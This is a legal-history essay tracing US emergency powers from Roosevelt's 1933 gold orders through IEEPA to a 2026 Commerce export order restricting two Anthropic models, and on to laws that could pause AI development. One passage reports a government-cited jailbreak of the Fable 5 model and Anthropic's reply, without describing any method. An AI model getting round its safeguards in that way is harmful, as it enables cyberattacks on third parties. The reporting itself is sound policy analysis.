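In *Bailey v. Orange Nat. Bank*, a closed New Jersey bank had not paid for newspaper advertisements that thanked its depositors and promoted a sale of new shares. The judge gave "banking business" its ordinary meaning, so the order did not stop the bank's officers from trying to save the bank. He thought it was a question of fact whether the advertisements were a reasonable way to do so.

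Congress had approved the closure before any of these disputes reached a judge, which is probably why so few people argued about the old text. The first serious test of section 5(b) concerned gold.

### Campbell's gold bars

Frederick Barber Campbell, a New York lawyer, deposited 13 gold bars with the Chase National Bank for safekeeping on 11 October 1932, and 14 more on 25 January 1933. Time's *Gold Indictment No. 1* values the 27 bars at $135,000, but prosecutors later put them at $200,000 or more. Chase agreed in writing to return the gold on demand.

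On 5 April 1933 Roosevelt ordered Americans to hand over most of their gold to the banks by 1 May, in exchange for other money. On 28 August he replaced that order with one that required owners to file a sworn return describing their gold and barred them from keeping any interest in it after 30 days without a license. Holdings of up to $100 were exempt. Roosevelt cited section 5(b), as Congress had rewritten it in March.

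Campbell asked Chase for his gold bars on 16 September, two days before the deadline for returns. Chase refused because of the President's orders, and Campbell sued the bank. A grand jury then indicted him for failing to report the gold, and a week later added a charge of keeping it without a license. Acting as his own lawyer, Campbell then sued the federal prosecutor, George Medalie, to stop the criminal case.

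Judge John Woolsey of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York decided all three cases on 16 November in *Campbell v. Chase Nat. Bank of City of New York* (1933). He dismissed both of Campbell's lawsuits without reaching the constitutional argument. The claim against Chase belonged in a state court because it was a contract dispute between New Yorkers, and the President's orders came up only as the bank's excuse for not returning the gold. The suit against Medalie was unnecessary because Campbell could make the same argument in his criminal case.

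In the criminal case, Campbell argued that gold bars, unlike coins, were an ordinary commodity and that Congress had no power over them. Woolsey answered that Congress could regulate bullion because of its effect on money. Congress's powers to coin money, regulate its value and borrow on the nation's credit would mean little if it could not control the metal behind the currency. He wrote that an emergency could not give Congress a new power, but might call for one that Congress had always had and never used.

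Woolsey also rejected the claim that Congress had handed its lawmaking to the President, because the statute set the policy and the penalty and left him the details. He found that "hoarding" was not too vague a word for a criminal law, since the *Oxford English Dictionary* gave examples of the verb from as early as the year 1000. He upheld the reporting rule because section 5(b) expressly let the President demand sworn information.

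He struck down the ownership ban because a power to regulate or prohibit hoarding did not let the President make people give up title to their gold. Forcing them to do so was a requisition, and Congress had given that power to the Secretary of the Treasury in section 3 of the Emergency Banking Act. The Secretary had to pay for any gold he requisitioned, and he had not yet used the power.

Which official gave the order mattered because the government owes compensation only when someone with authority takes the property. Woolsey relied on a case from Alaska, where an army general had occupied a company's mining claim in 1900 without authority. The Supreme Court held that the government had no duty to pay until the Secretary of War approved the occupation. By the same reasoning, an owner who obeyed Roosevelt might lose his gold with no right to payment, yet he risked ten years in prison if he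 disobeyed. Woolsey dismissed the charge of keeping the gold but ordered Campbell to stand trial for failing to report it.

Woolsey's approach would have made Proclamation 2039 harder to defend, although he was not ruling on the bank closure and accepted that the crisis had been real. He would not read "hoarding" to cover a power that Congress had given to someone else, even during the Depression and after Congress had broadened the statute. In March, Roosevelt had relied on the same word to stop domestic checks, although the statute then excluded domestic credit.

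Woolsey quoted in full the clause in which Congress approved orders issued "hereafter", but he still struck down part of an order issued in August. He did not explain why the clause made no difference, but the result fits Senator Reed's view that it did not protect an order that went beyond section 5(b).

The government repaired the defect within eleven weeks. On 28 December the Treasury issued its own order requiring people to deliver their gold. On 30 January 1934 Congress passed the Gold Reserve Act, which "approved, ratified, and confirmed" what Roosevelt had done under the Act of 9 March. The United States District Court for the Southern District of California later described that clause as an attempt to nullify rulings such as Woolsey's. The attempt only partly succeeded. A federal judge in Massachusetts ruled against the August order in 1935, but a federal appeals court took the opposite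 view in 1943.

### The freeze of 1940

Roosevelt next considered section 5(b) in December 1937, after Japanese aircraft attacked the *Panay*, an American gunboat in China. Herman Oliphant, the Treasury's general counsel, wrote a secret memorandum arguing that the President could declare an emergency and prohibit foreign exchange dealings with Japan. Roosevelt said he had completely forgotten about the Act and decided not to use it.

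Germany invaded Denmark and Norway on 9 April 1940, and American officials feared that the Germans would get hold of Danish and Norwegian assets in the United States. Bernard Bernstein, a Treasury lawyer, adapted the drafts written for Japan, and Roosevelt froze the assets on 10 April. Their owners kept title to them, but nobody could deal in them without a license. Roosevelt relied on an emergency concerning neutrality and defense that he had declared in 1939, not on the banking emergency of 1933.

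Some government lawyers thought section 5(b) covered bank transfers but not securities such as shares and bonds. Bernstein persuaded Attorney General Robert Jackson that it covered both. On 7 May Congress approved the freeze in a joint resolution and amended section 5(b) to include securities expressly. It rejected a proposal that would have ended the resolution after a year.

Roosevelt had again acted on a disputed reading of the statute, and Congress had again approved his action and rewritten the text to fit it. But the legal risk was much smaller than in 1933, because Congress had already authorized the use of section 5(b) in peacetime and the property belonged to foreigners. Legislators also had nearly four weeks to consider it, instead of one afternoon.

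Congress did the same thing a third time in December 1941, after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The First War Powers Act let the President take ownership of foreign property as well as freeze it. It also approved earlier actions under the Trading with the Enemy Act that would have been lawful if the new text had already been in force. Reed had proposed this test for the bank holiday in 1933, and this time Congress wrote it into the statute. By then the freeze covered more than $7 billion of property.

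In *Markham v. Cabell* (1945), an American lawyer sought to collect his fees from the seized assets of an Italian insurance company, and the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether the 1917 Act's rules on creditors applied in the new war. The Court wrote that the legislation "automatically went into effect again" when war broke out. Critics of the bank holiday could cite that phrase as suggesting that the Act was dormant between the wars. But the Court was discussing claims against enemy property, which make little sense without an enemy, and Section 5(b) did not depend on having one.

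Justice Harold Burton added in a separate opinion that the 1933 amendment applied the President's power to conditions inside the country instead of its international relations. This implies that the earlier power mainly covered foreign dealings. The evidence is slight, because Burton made the remark in a footnote and did not discuss the word "hoarding".

### Emergencies that did not end

The orders of March 1933 remained in force long after the banks reopened. In *Proclamation 2070*, Roosevelt (1933) explained that he was releasing the state nonmember banks to return sole control over them to state officials. According to Truman, each new Federal Reserve member needed its own Treasury license until the end of 1945. Truman released the member banks by order in 1947, but the declared emergency continued after that.

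In December 1950, during the Korean War, Truman declared another emergency, over the threat of communism. He used section 5(b) to impose sanctions on China and North Korea, and later presidents relied on the same declaration for different purposes. In 1968 President Lyndon Johnson cited it to limit the money Americans could invest abroad. Between 1972 and 1976 Congress let the main export-control law lapse four times, and Presidents Nixon and Ford used section 5(b) to keep the controls in force. One congressman complained that the administration had no reason to press for a new export law while it had this substitute.

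The courts disagreed about whether the President could use an old emergency power in a new emergency. In 1962 the federal trial court in *Briddle* dismissed charges under Roosevelt's gold order because the banking crisis was over. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected that reasoning in *Pike v. United States* (1965). Robert Pike and Ryk Brouwer, who had been convicted under the same order, argued that Congress had given the President the power only for the crisis of 1933. The government agreed that the crisis had ended but pointed to the emergency Truman had declared, which later presidents had renewed and expressly connected to the gold order.

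The judges upheld the convictions because Congress had written "any other period of national emergency" and had enacted those words again in 1940 and 1941, when it was most unlikely to have had the bank failures of 1933 in mind. After *Pike*, *Briddle* was no longer an authority on how long the power lasted. The judges did not discuss the remark in *Briddle* that the closure of 6 March was unauthorized. They also left open whether a court could ever decide that an emergency had ended, because Pike and Brouwer conceded that Truman's emergency still existed.

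### The import surcharge of 1971

In August 1971 President Richard Nixon imposed a temporary surcharge of 10 percent on many imports. He wanted other countries to raise the value of their currencies against the dollar, which would make American exports cheaper. He declared an emergency and claimed authority under statutes "including but not limited to" two trade laws. He did not name the Trading with the Enemy Act, partly because he was about to meet the Emperor of Japan, whose country was the main target. Nixon ended the surcharge in December, after the other governments agreed on new exchange rates.

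Yoshida International, a New Jersey company that imported zippers from its Japanese parent, sued to get its money back in the case that became *United States v. Yoshida International*. If it won, the government would have to refund about $500 million to importers.

In 1974 three judges of the U.S. Customs Court ruled for Yoshida. They found that neither trade law authorized the surcharge. The government's lawyers turned to section 5(b), which since 1941 had let the President "regulate" the "importation" of property in which foreigners had an interest. The judges did not accept that this included setting import duties, a power the Constitution gives to Congress. They wrote that approving a power that did not exist would be "the deadliest of blows to our Constitution".

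The Court of Customs and Patent Appeals reversed the decision in 1975. It agreed that the trade laws did not authorize the surcharge, but held that a surcharge was one way to regulate imports and that Congress had meant section 5(b) to be broad. The court did not give the President unlimited power over tariffs, and it stressed that Nixon's measure was limited, temporary and reasonably related to the emergency he had declared.

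The reversal was the high point of section 5(b) in the courts. It also suggests that a President can defend an order with a statute he did not cite, which might have helped Roosevelt if a better statute had existed. The appeals court's reading of "regulate" has held up less well. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), a case about President Donald Trump's tariffs, the Supreme Court refused to find a power to impose tariffs in similar words in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA).

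### The Senate inquiry and the National Emergencies Act

By the time the appeals court ruled, Congress was already reconsidering emergency powers. The Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal had made many members distrust the presidency. In 1973 the Senate set up a special committee under Frank Church of Idaho and Charles Mathias of Maryland to find a way to end Truman's emergency of 1950. The senators discovered that four emergencies were still in force: Roosevelt's from 1933, Truman's, and two declared by Nixon.

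The committee warned that the statutes available in an emergency gave a President "enough authority to rule the country without reference to normal constitutional processes". An old declaration could activate any of them, even if it was unrelated to the matter at hand.

Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 14 September 1976. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Act ended the powers that depended on the four declarations from 1978, but did not formally cancel the declarations themselves. A President now has to publish a new declaration, send it to Congress and specify which statutes he intends to use. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. At first, Congress could end an emergency by a vote of both chambers that the President could not veto. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such votes were unconstitutional, so Congress now has to pass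 a joint resolution, which he can veto.

These rules would have required little of Roosevelt in March 1933, because he had declared an emergency publicly and named his statute. They would mainly have stopped his successors from using his declaration decades later. But in 1976 Congress exempted section 5(b) from the Act at the Ford administration's request, so the Act did not prevent even that. Section 5(b) was then the only legal basis for the sanctions on Cuba, North Korea and several other countries.

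### How Congress divided the power in 1977

Representative Jonathan Bingham of New York led the House subcommittee handling the exemption. In January 1977 he proposed repealing section 5(b). When that failed, he introduced a bill under which most trade embargoes would have expired after 60 days unless Congress voted to continue them. Carter administration officials angered Bingham by seeking to keep nearly all the existing powers, but they offered to declare a new emergency each time and to inform Congress, and he accepted the compromise. The law that President Jimmy Carter signed on 28 December 1977 placed more limits on procedure than on the sanctions themselves.

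Congress confined section 5(b) to "the time of war" and removed its exemption from the National Emergencies Act. Sanctions already in force could continue if the President renewed them every year. For new peacetime emergencies, Congress created IEEPA, which requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" whose source lies wholly or substantially outside the United States. Under IEEPA, the President can freeze foreign property but cannot take ownership of it or control purely domestic transactions.

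Congress did not change section 4 of the Emergency Banking Act, which provides a separate power to close banks. The table compares how the powers would apply to another run on American banks.

| | Section 5(b), 1933 to 1977 | Section 5(b) since 1977 | IEEPA | Section 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the President can use it | War or any national emergency he declares | War | A declared emergency over a mainly or partly foreign threat | An emergency period he proclaims |
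| Payments between two firms in Ohio | Covered | Covered in war | Not covered | Covered at Federal Reserve members |
| Payments abroad | Covered | Covered in war | Covered | Covered at Federal Reserve members |
| Hoarding of cash at home | Covered | Covered in war | Not covered | No direct power, but member banks can be stopped from paying out cash |
| State nonmember banks | Covered | Covered in war | Only for dealings with a foreign interest | Not covered |

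A President facing the same crisis in peacetime therefore could not reissue Proclamation 2039 under the statute Roosevelt cited. If foreigners were draining the country's reserves, he might use IEEPA to stop their withdrawals, but he could not use it to stop an Ohio depositor from withdrawing cash to hide at home. The 1977 law in effect restored the exclusion of domestic credit that Congress had removed on 9 March 1933, and extended it to all purely domestic dealings.

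A president could still close the national banks and the other members of the Federal Reserve System under section 4, which remains in the code as *Emergency limitations and restrictions on business of members of Federal Reserve System*. To close state banks outside the System, he would have to ask the governors, as Hoover's officials did on the night of 3 March, or ask Congress for the authority.

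The Treasury formally canceled Proclamations 2039 and 2040 in December 1982, calling them and the related orders "obsolete for many years".

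## The 2026 export-control order against two AI models

The export controls that Nixon and Ford kept in force under section 5(b) now have their own statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department licenses exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. In June 2026 the department applied the act for the first time to people using an AI model over the internet. As a result, nobody outside Anthropic could use the company's two most powerful models for two weeks, and the public went more than 18 days without access to either.

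### The order and its withdrawal

Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Mythos 5 was very good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic meant it for governments and selected firms. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards to stop customers using those skills in cyberattacks. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

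At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. In its main sentence, quoted in News Times (2026), Lutnick required the company to obtain a license "until further notice" before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The requirement covered even transfers to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience.

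Anthropic could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it disagreed with the order but would comply. Its older models stayed available.

The shutdown also affected the government's security work. Defense One (2026) relayed a report that red teams at the National Security Agency (NSA), the staff who attack systems to find their weaknesses, had lost access to Mythos. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

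On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. He did not mention Fable 5, so the public still had neither model. On 30 June he withdrew the license requirement for both, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and report them, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on releasing current and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The government therefore gained some influence over models that Anthropic had not yet built.

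### How the export rules work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the export-control system through regulations that treat some conduct inside the United States, as well as sending controlled items abroad, as exporting. Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States has exported it to that person's home country. For example, if a California firm shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer in its own office, the law treats the designs as sent to India. The rule does not apply to releases to US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

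Lutnick used an is-informed letter, which tells a company that it needs a license for specified exports. Officials can send one without publishing a rule or inviting comments, and it takes effect immediately. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China. The department does not publish these letters. Before June 2026, no letter had covered every foreigner.

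The letter cited two provisions:

- **50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)**, part of the Export Control Reform Act, lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. According to an expert quoted by Reuters, the department had never used this power before.
- **15 C.F.R. 744.22(b)**, part of the department's own regulations, lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries. China and Russia are among them.

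### Whether using a model is an export

Anthropic runs its models on its own servers, so a customer in Toronto who types a question receives an answer but not a copy of the model. Whether the company has exported anything depends on what the law is meant to control. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three possibilities: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

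The weights are the billions of numbers that make up a model, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. They fit the export rules best, but they stay with Anthropic, so a control on them would affect some of its foreign employees but not its ordinary customers.

A model's answers might also count as technology, because the regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use something. An answer that helped a foreign customer build a controlled hacking tool could qualify. Lutnick did not rely on this theory. He required a license for the models themselves and, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), did not identify any controlled item that they would help someone make.

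To cut off customers, the government needed access to count as an export, but the department's past statements contradicted that position. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security took the view that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies had relied for years on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a blog essay for the Harvard Law Review, adds that the bureau explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a "release".

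The government's best reply is that access to a model gives away some of the technology if a rival can use enough of its answers to reproduce much of what it can do. In this process, called distillation, the rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself had complained that Chinese laboratories did this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, although a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. That comparison is convincing for a customer who asks a few hundred questions and weaker for a laboratory that asks millions, but Lutnick's order did not distinguish between them.

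Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to remote use. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, which suggests that members thought the department lacked the power. This evidence is limited, because the Senate had not passed the bill and House members may only have wanted to remove doubt, as Senator Reed did in 1933. The bureau's opinions are stronger evidence against the government.

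The order was therefore probably lawful where it kept foreign employees away from the weights, if the weights counted as controlled technology, which was itself a new claim. A regulation from January 2025 would have put some model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the regulation. The order had a poor legal basis for restricting customers who only typed questions.

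### A rule for named countries applied to every foreigner

Even if access to the models counted as an export, the military-intelligence rule covered particular countries, and Lutnick applied it to Canadians and the French as well. He wrote that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave this fear some factual basis, but called a worldwide license requirement on those grounds "without precedent".

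The government could defend the order's breadth much as Roosevelt's lawyers could defend the ban on paying out gold. A narrower order might have been easy to evade, because Anthropic could not tell a Chinese intelligence officer with a Singapore account from a real business in Singapore, just as a bank clerk could not pick out a hoarder.

But almost any product sold abroad can reach China through a third country. If that possibility were enough, the list of countries in the regulation would hardly matter. Section 5(b)'s exclusion of domestic credit raised the same difficulty in 1933.

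The other provision Lutnick relied on, covering emerging technologies, does not depend on a list of countries, but using it raised a question of procedure. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent him twelve questions in a letter, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had gone through the interagency review and public notice that they believed the Act required before officials could treat the models as an emerging technology. They also asked to see the technical evaluations and whether other companies' models had the same abilities.

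Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that officials who send an is-informed letter "don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" as they do for a license. The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but he said a letter did not need their formal approval. He may be right about is-informed letters in general, but that explanation does not answer the members' question, which was about the steps for identifying a new technology rather than for granting a license.

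### The government's security case and Anthropic's reply

The dispute about the facts began with a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side, which Rozenshtein summarizes. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown officials how Fable 5 could be jailbroken. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that export controls were a last resort.

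Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The demonstration it reviewed turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which it said other public models could also find. Before the launch, its own staff, the US and British governments and outside firms had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a method that worked across a wide range of tasks. The company conceded that nobody could yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the government would essentially halt all new releases by the leading developers.

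These accounts are less contradictory than they sound, because the flaws in the demonstration could have been trivial, as Anthropic said, while officials worried about what a more determined attacker might get from the same method. Lutnick's letter did not describe the evidence, so outsiders could not tell how realistic that worry was. Kessler later said that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said such assessments came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

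The government's motives were also in question. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put it on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. The order also looked selective, because officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. The security concern could still have been real.

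### The lawsuit by Legion LegalTech

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, an American company with some employees in Canada, ran its litigation software on Fable 5. On 23 June it filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* in the federal court in Washington, asking the judge to set aside the order. It also planned to seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

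Legion argued that the order went beyond both the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports. In its complaint, Legion also relied on IEEPA's protection for "informational materials", such as publications, arguing that a model and its answers are information.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The court therefore never ruled on whether remote use is an export. If Legion had continued, the government would probably have argued that the judge no longer had an order to set aside. Short emergency measures are hard to challenge for this reason, and no federal court ruled on the first days of the 1933 bank holiday for a similar reason.

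### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Donald Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He told agencies to design a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models, those at or near the limit of current capability. A developer could ask whether its model's cyber abilities were strong enough to make it a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director would decide. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other partners.

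Trump had called off an earlier signing in May, about three hours before the ceremony. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that Sacks had telephoned Trump with the industry's worry that voluntary review would turn into licensing. They warned that without a settled process, the government would respond to a serious AI threat with whatever the White House could put together under pressure. Lutnick sent his letter less than three weeks later.

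Trump stated in section 3(c) of the order he signed that nothing in "this section" authorized a mandatory license or permit for developing or releasing new AI models. Lutnick did not breach that provision, because it did not bar officials from using licensing powers granted elsewhere, and in section 5(a) Trump left agencies' existing legal authority intact. Still, a developer who read the order on 2 June would hardly have expected to need a license ten days later for a model it had already released.

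Kessler's testimony also suggests that companies are under some pressure to take part in the voluntary system. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next company to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### Requests to OpenAI and to the cryptographers

Two White House offices asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 model to a small group of government-approved partners shortly before its planned release. According to Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and released the model to those partners on 26 June. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was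 the best way to get the model to everyone as soon as possible, according to The Information.

Later in the year the government asked for something closer to a halt in development. Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told officials that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, and the NSA asked them to pause this work. The press reported the request in early December, but Reuters' sources, quoted in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), said that Anthropic had held back such work since October and that Google's had almost stopped in November. However, VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that it is unclear whether all the companies complied.

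In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and were consulting the government on what to disclose. They did not announce a pause. The NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and let the agency see major findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be legally binding or who would enforce them.

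| What the government did | Form | Legal power cited | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Order, with penalties | Export Control Reform Act and export regulations | Foreign access, and in practice all access |
| Review of new models, 2 June | Voluntary system | None over companies | Nothing |
| GPT-5.6, late June | Request | None reported | Release beyond approved partners |
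| Cryptography research, autumn | Request | None reported | Research at up to three companies |

Only the June letter to Anthropic was a legal command. But the cryptography request went further in one respect, because it stopped research inside the companies, whereas Lutnick had restricted only who could receive two finished models. Officials need no statute to make a request, and a company that agrees has little to challenge in court. A company can in theory refuse, but refusing was harder after 12 June, when companies had seen what the Commerce Department could do to a model already on the market. VandeHei also reports that the administration has privately rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

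### Comparison with the bank holiday

Roosevelt and Lutnick each relied on a legal text that covered only part of what he ordered. Section 5(b) covered gold and foreign exchange but not domestic checks, and the export rules probably covered model weights but not ordinary remote use. Lutnick had the advantage that nobody doubted his statute applied in peacetime. His case was also slightly better than Roosevelt's at its weakest point. Congress had expressly excluded domestic credit from the President's power, whereas the main obstacles for Lutnick were regulations and opinions that his own department had written and could revise, though it had not done so before he sent the letter.

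The bank holiday was far broader, since Roosevelt closed every bank in the country on the same terms. Lutnick restricted two models from one company and left its competitors alone, which is why people suspected retaliation. He also never told Anthropic to cut off Americans, who lost access because the company could not separate them from foreigners. If it had found a way to check nationality, it could have restored their access. The same letter might therefore fail to halt a model whose owner already knew its customers' nationalities.

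Proclamation 2039 was public, so anyone could compare it with the 1917 Act, but Lutnick wrote privately to one company. The public first learned of the order from Anthropic and could not read its full legal grounds until Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. By then, experts had spent several days guessing which law Lutnick had used.

Roosevelt set the bank holiday to end on 9 March, then extended it indefinitely. Lutnick's order had no end date, and he withdrew it after 18 days. In both cases officials eased a broad ban by making exceptions, starting with the institutions they trusted most.

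The largest difference is how Congress responded. In 1933 it approved the President's order within three days and rewrote the statute to cover it. In 2026 four House members sent questions and a committee took testimony after the order had ended, but Congress did not ratify the order. If Lutnick lacked authority over remote users on 12 June, no later statute has supplied it, and the department would face the same objection if it sent another such letter.

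## Which existing laws could stop AI development

An AI halt can take at least four forms. The government might block all access to a released model, or only foreign access. It might forbid large training runs, which use thousands of chips for weeks or months to produce a new frontier model. It might also stop companies from using and studying their own models internally, which the public would probably not notice.

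The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic barred foreign access and in practice withdrew two models. The NSA's autumn request concerned internal research but was not an order. No American official is publicly known to have ordered a company to stop a training run.

The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 survey, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, asked whether the government could license AI development without new legislation. Its short answer was no, but it ranked about a dozen laws by how much they might help, with the Defense Production Act first, followed by export controls and emergency powers. That order still looks right, although the legal position under almost every one of these laws has since changed.

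### Priorities and allocations under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the President direct private industry for national defense. The Mercatus Center quotes the law's definition of "national defense", which now includes homeland security and emergency preparedness. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have made the law a general tool of economic intervention. Unlike Roosevelt in 1933, a President using it would not have to argue about whether it applies in peacetime.

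Section 101 contains the powers most relevant to a halt. Under the priorities power, the government can make a company perform a defense contract before its other work. If the Pentagon placed a priority order for most of a cloud company's chips, an AI developer renting the same chips would have to wait. But the government would have to want the computing capacity and pay for it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, agencies used this power to speed up the supply of masks and ventilators. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened in February 2026 to use the Act to obtain AI rather than halt it, warning that he might compel Anthropic to supply its models without the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

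The allocation power is a better basis for a ban. The President may "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary or appropriate for national defense. Chips are materials, data centers are facilities, and rented computing is a service. The Institute suggested in its survey that officials could allocate chips only to developers that met safety requirements, or order the others to work on something else.

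History supports using the Act to restrict activity, although some critics argue that it covers only production. The survey called that objection legally dubious. Congress based the allocation clause on a 1942 statute, and under the earlier wartime system the War Production Board closed nonessential gold mines to free miners and equipment for more useful metals. In November 1951, under the new Act, the National Production Authority banned the manufacture of color television sets for the public. The Commerce Department's current regulations still provide for allocation orders that make a company stop producing an item or stop using particular facilities.

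However, those halts moved scarce resources into the defense effort. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting that market, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. He could plausibly make these findings about advanced chips if the government needed them to find and repair software flaws. The findings would be much harder to make if he only wanted the chips to sit idle. Roosevelt had a similar difficulty when he used a power over hoarding to stop domestic checks.

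Administrations have rarely used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to reserve masks, gloves and other scarce protective equipment for domestic use and to bar their export without its approval. That is a precedent for keeping scarce chips in the country, but a poor one for denying foreigners access to a model, which does not run out when they use it. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* suggests saving the allocation power for emergencies. Willfully disobeying an order is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is small for a company that spends billions on training, so the threat of prison for executives would matter more.

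### Reporting and joint pauses

Section 705 lets the President collect information from industry. President Biden relied on it in his 2023 executive order on AI, and from January 2024 the Commerce Department required developers to report on their training runs, the security of their model weights and their safety tests. According to the survey, past uses were mostly one-time studies of an industry, so a permanent reporting duty was unusual. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but section 705 remains in force. It cannot stop a training run, but officials enforcing a ban would need something like it to learn who was training what.

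Section 708 could help companies that wanted to pause together. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to start no large training runs for three months, a customer could sue them under antitrust law because competitors would be agreeing to limit output. Under section 708, the President can bring companies together to make a voluntary agreement for national defense, and companies that follow it have a defense against such suits. The survey mentions agreements to pause, or to set a pace for the growth of training runs.

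The government has to take part. The President, or an official acting for him, must find that there may be a direct threat to national defense and approve the agreement. The Attorney General must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the same purpose. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency also used section 708 for an agreement on distributing medical supplies during the pandemic.

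A section 708 agreement could cover all four kinds of halt, including a halt to internal research, which the other laws hardly restrict. But it binds only the companies that join, and they can leave. A company that expected a rival to keep training would have little reason to sign.

### An Act that expires on 11 December

Section 708 is permanent, but most of the Act is temporary. The temporary parts lapsed from October to November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, and Congress then extended them to 30 January and later to 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding law, extended them again to 11 December. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the Senate passed the stopgap by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and that it became law on 2 September. Unless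 Congress acts again, the powers to allocate chips and demand information will expire on 11 December.

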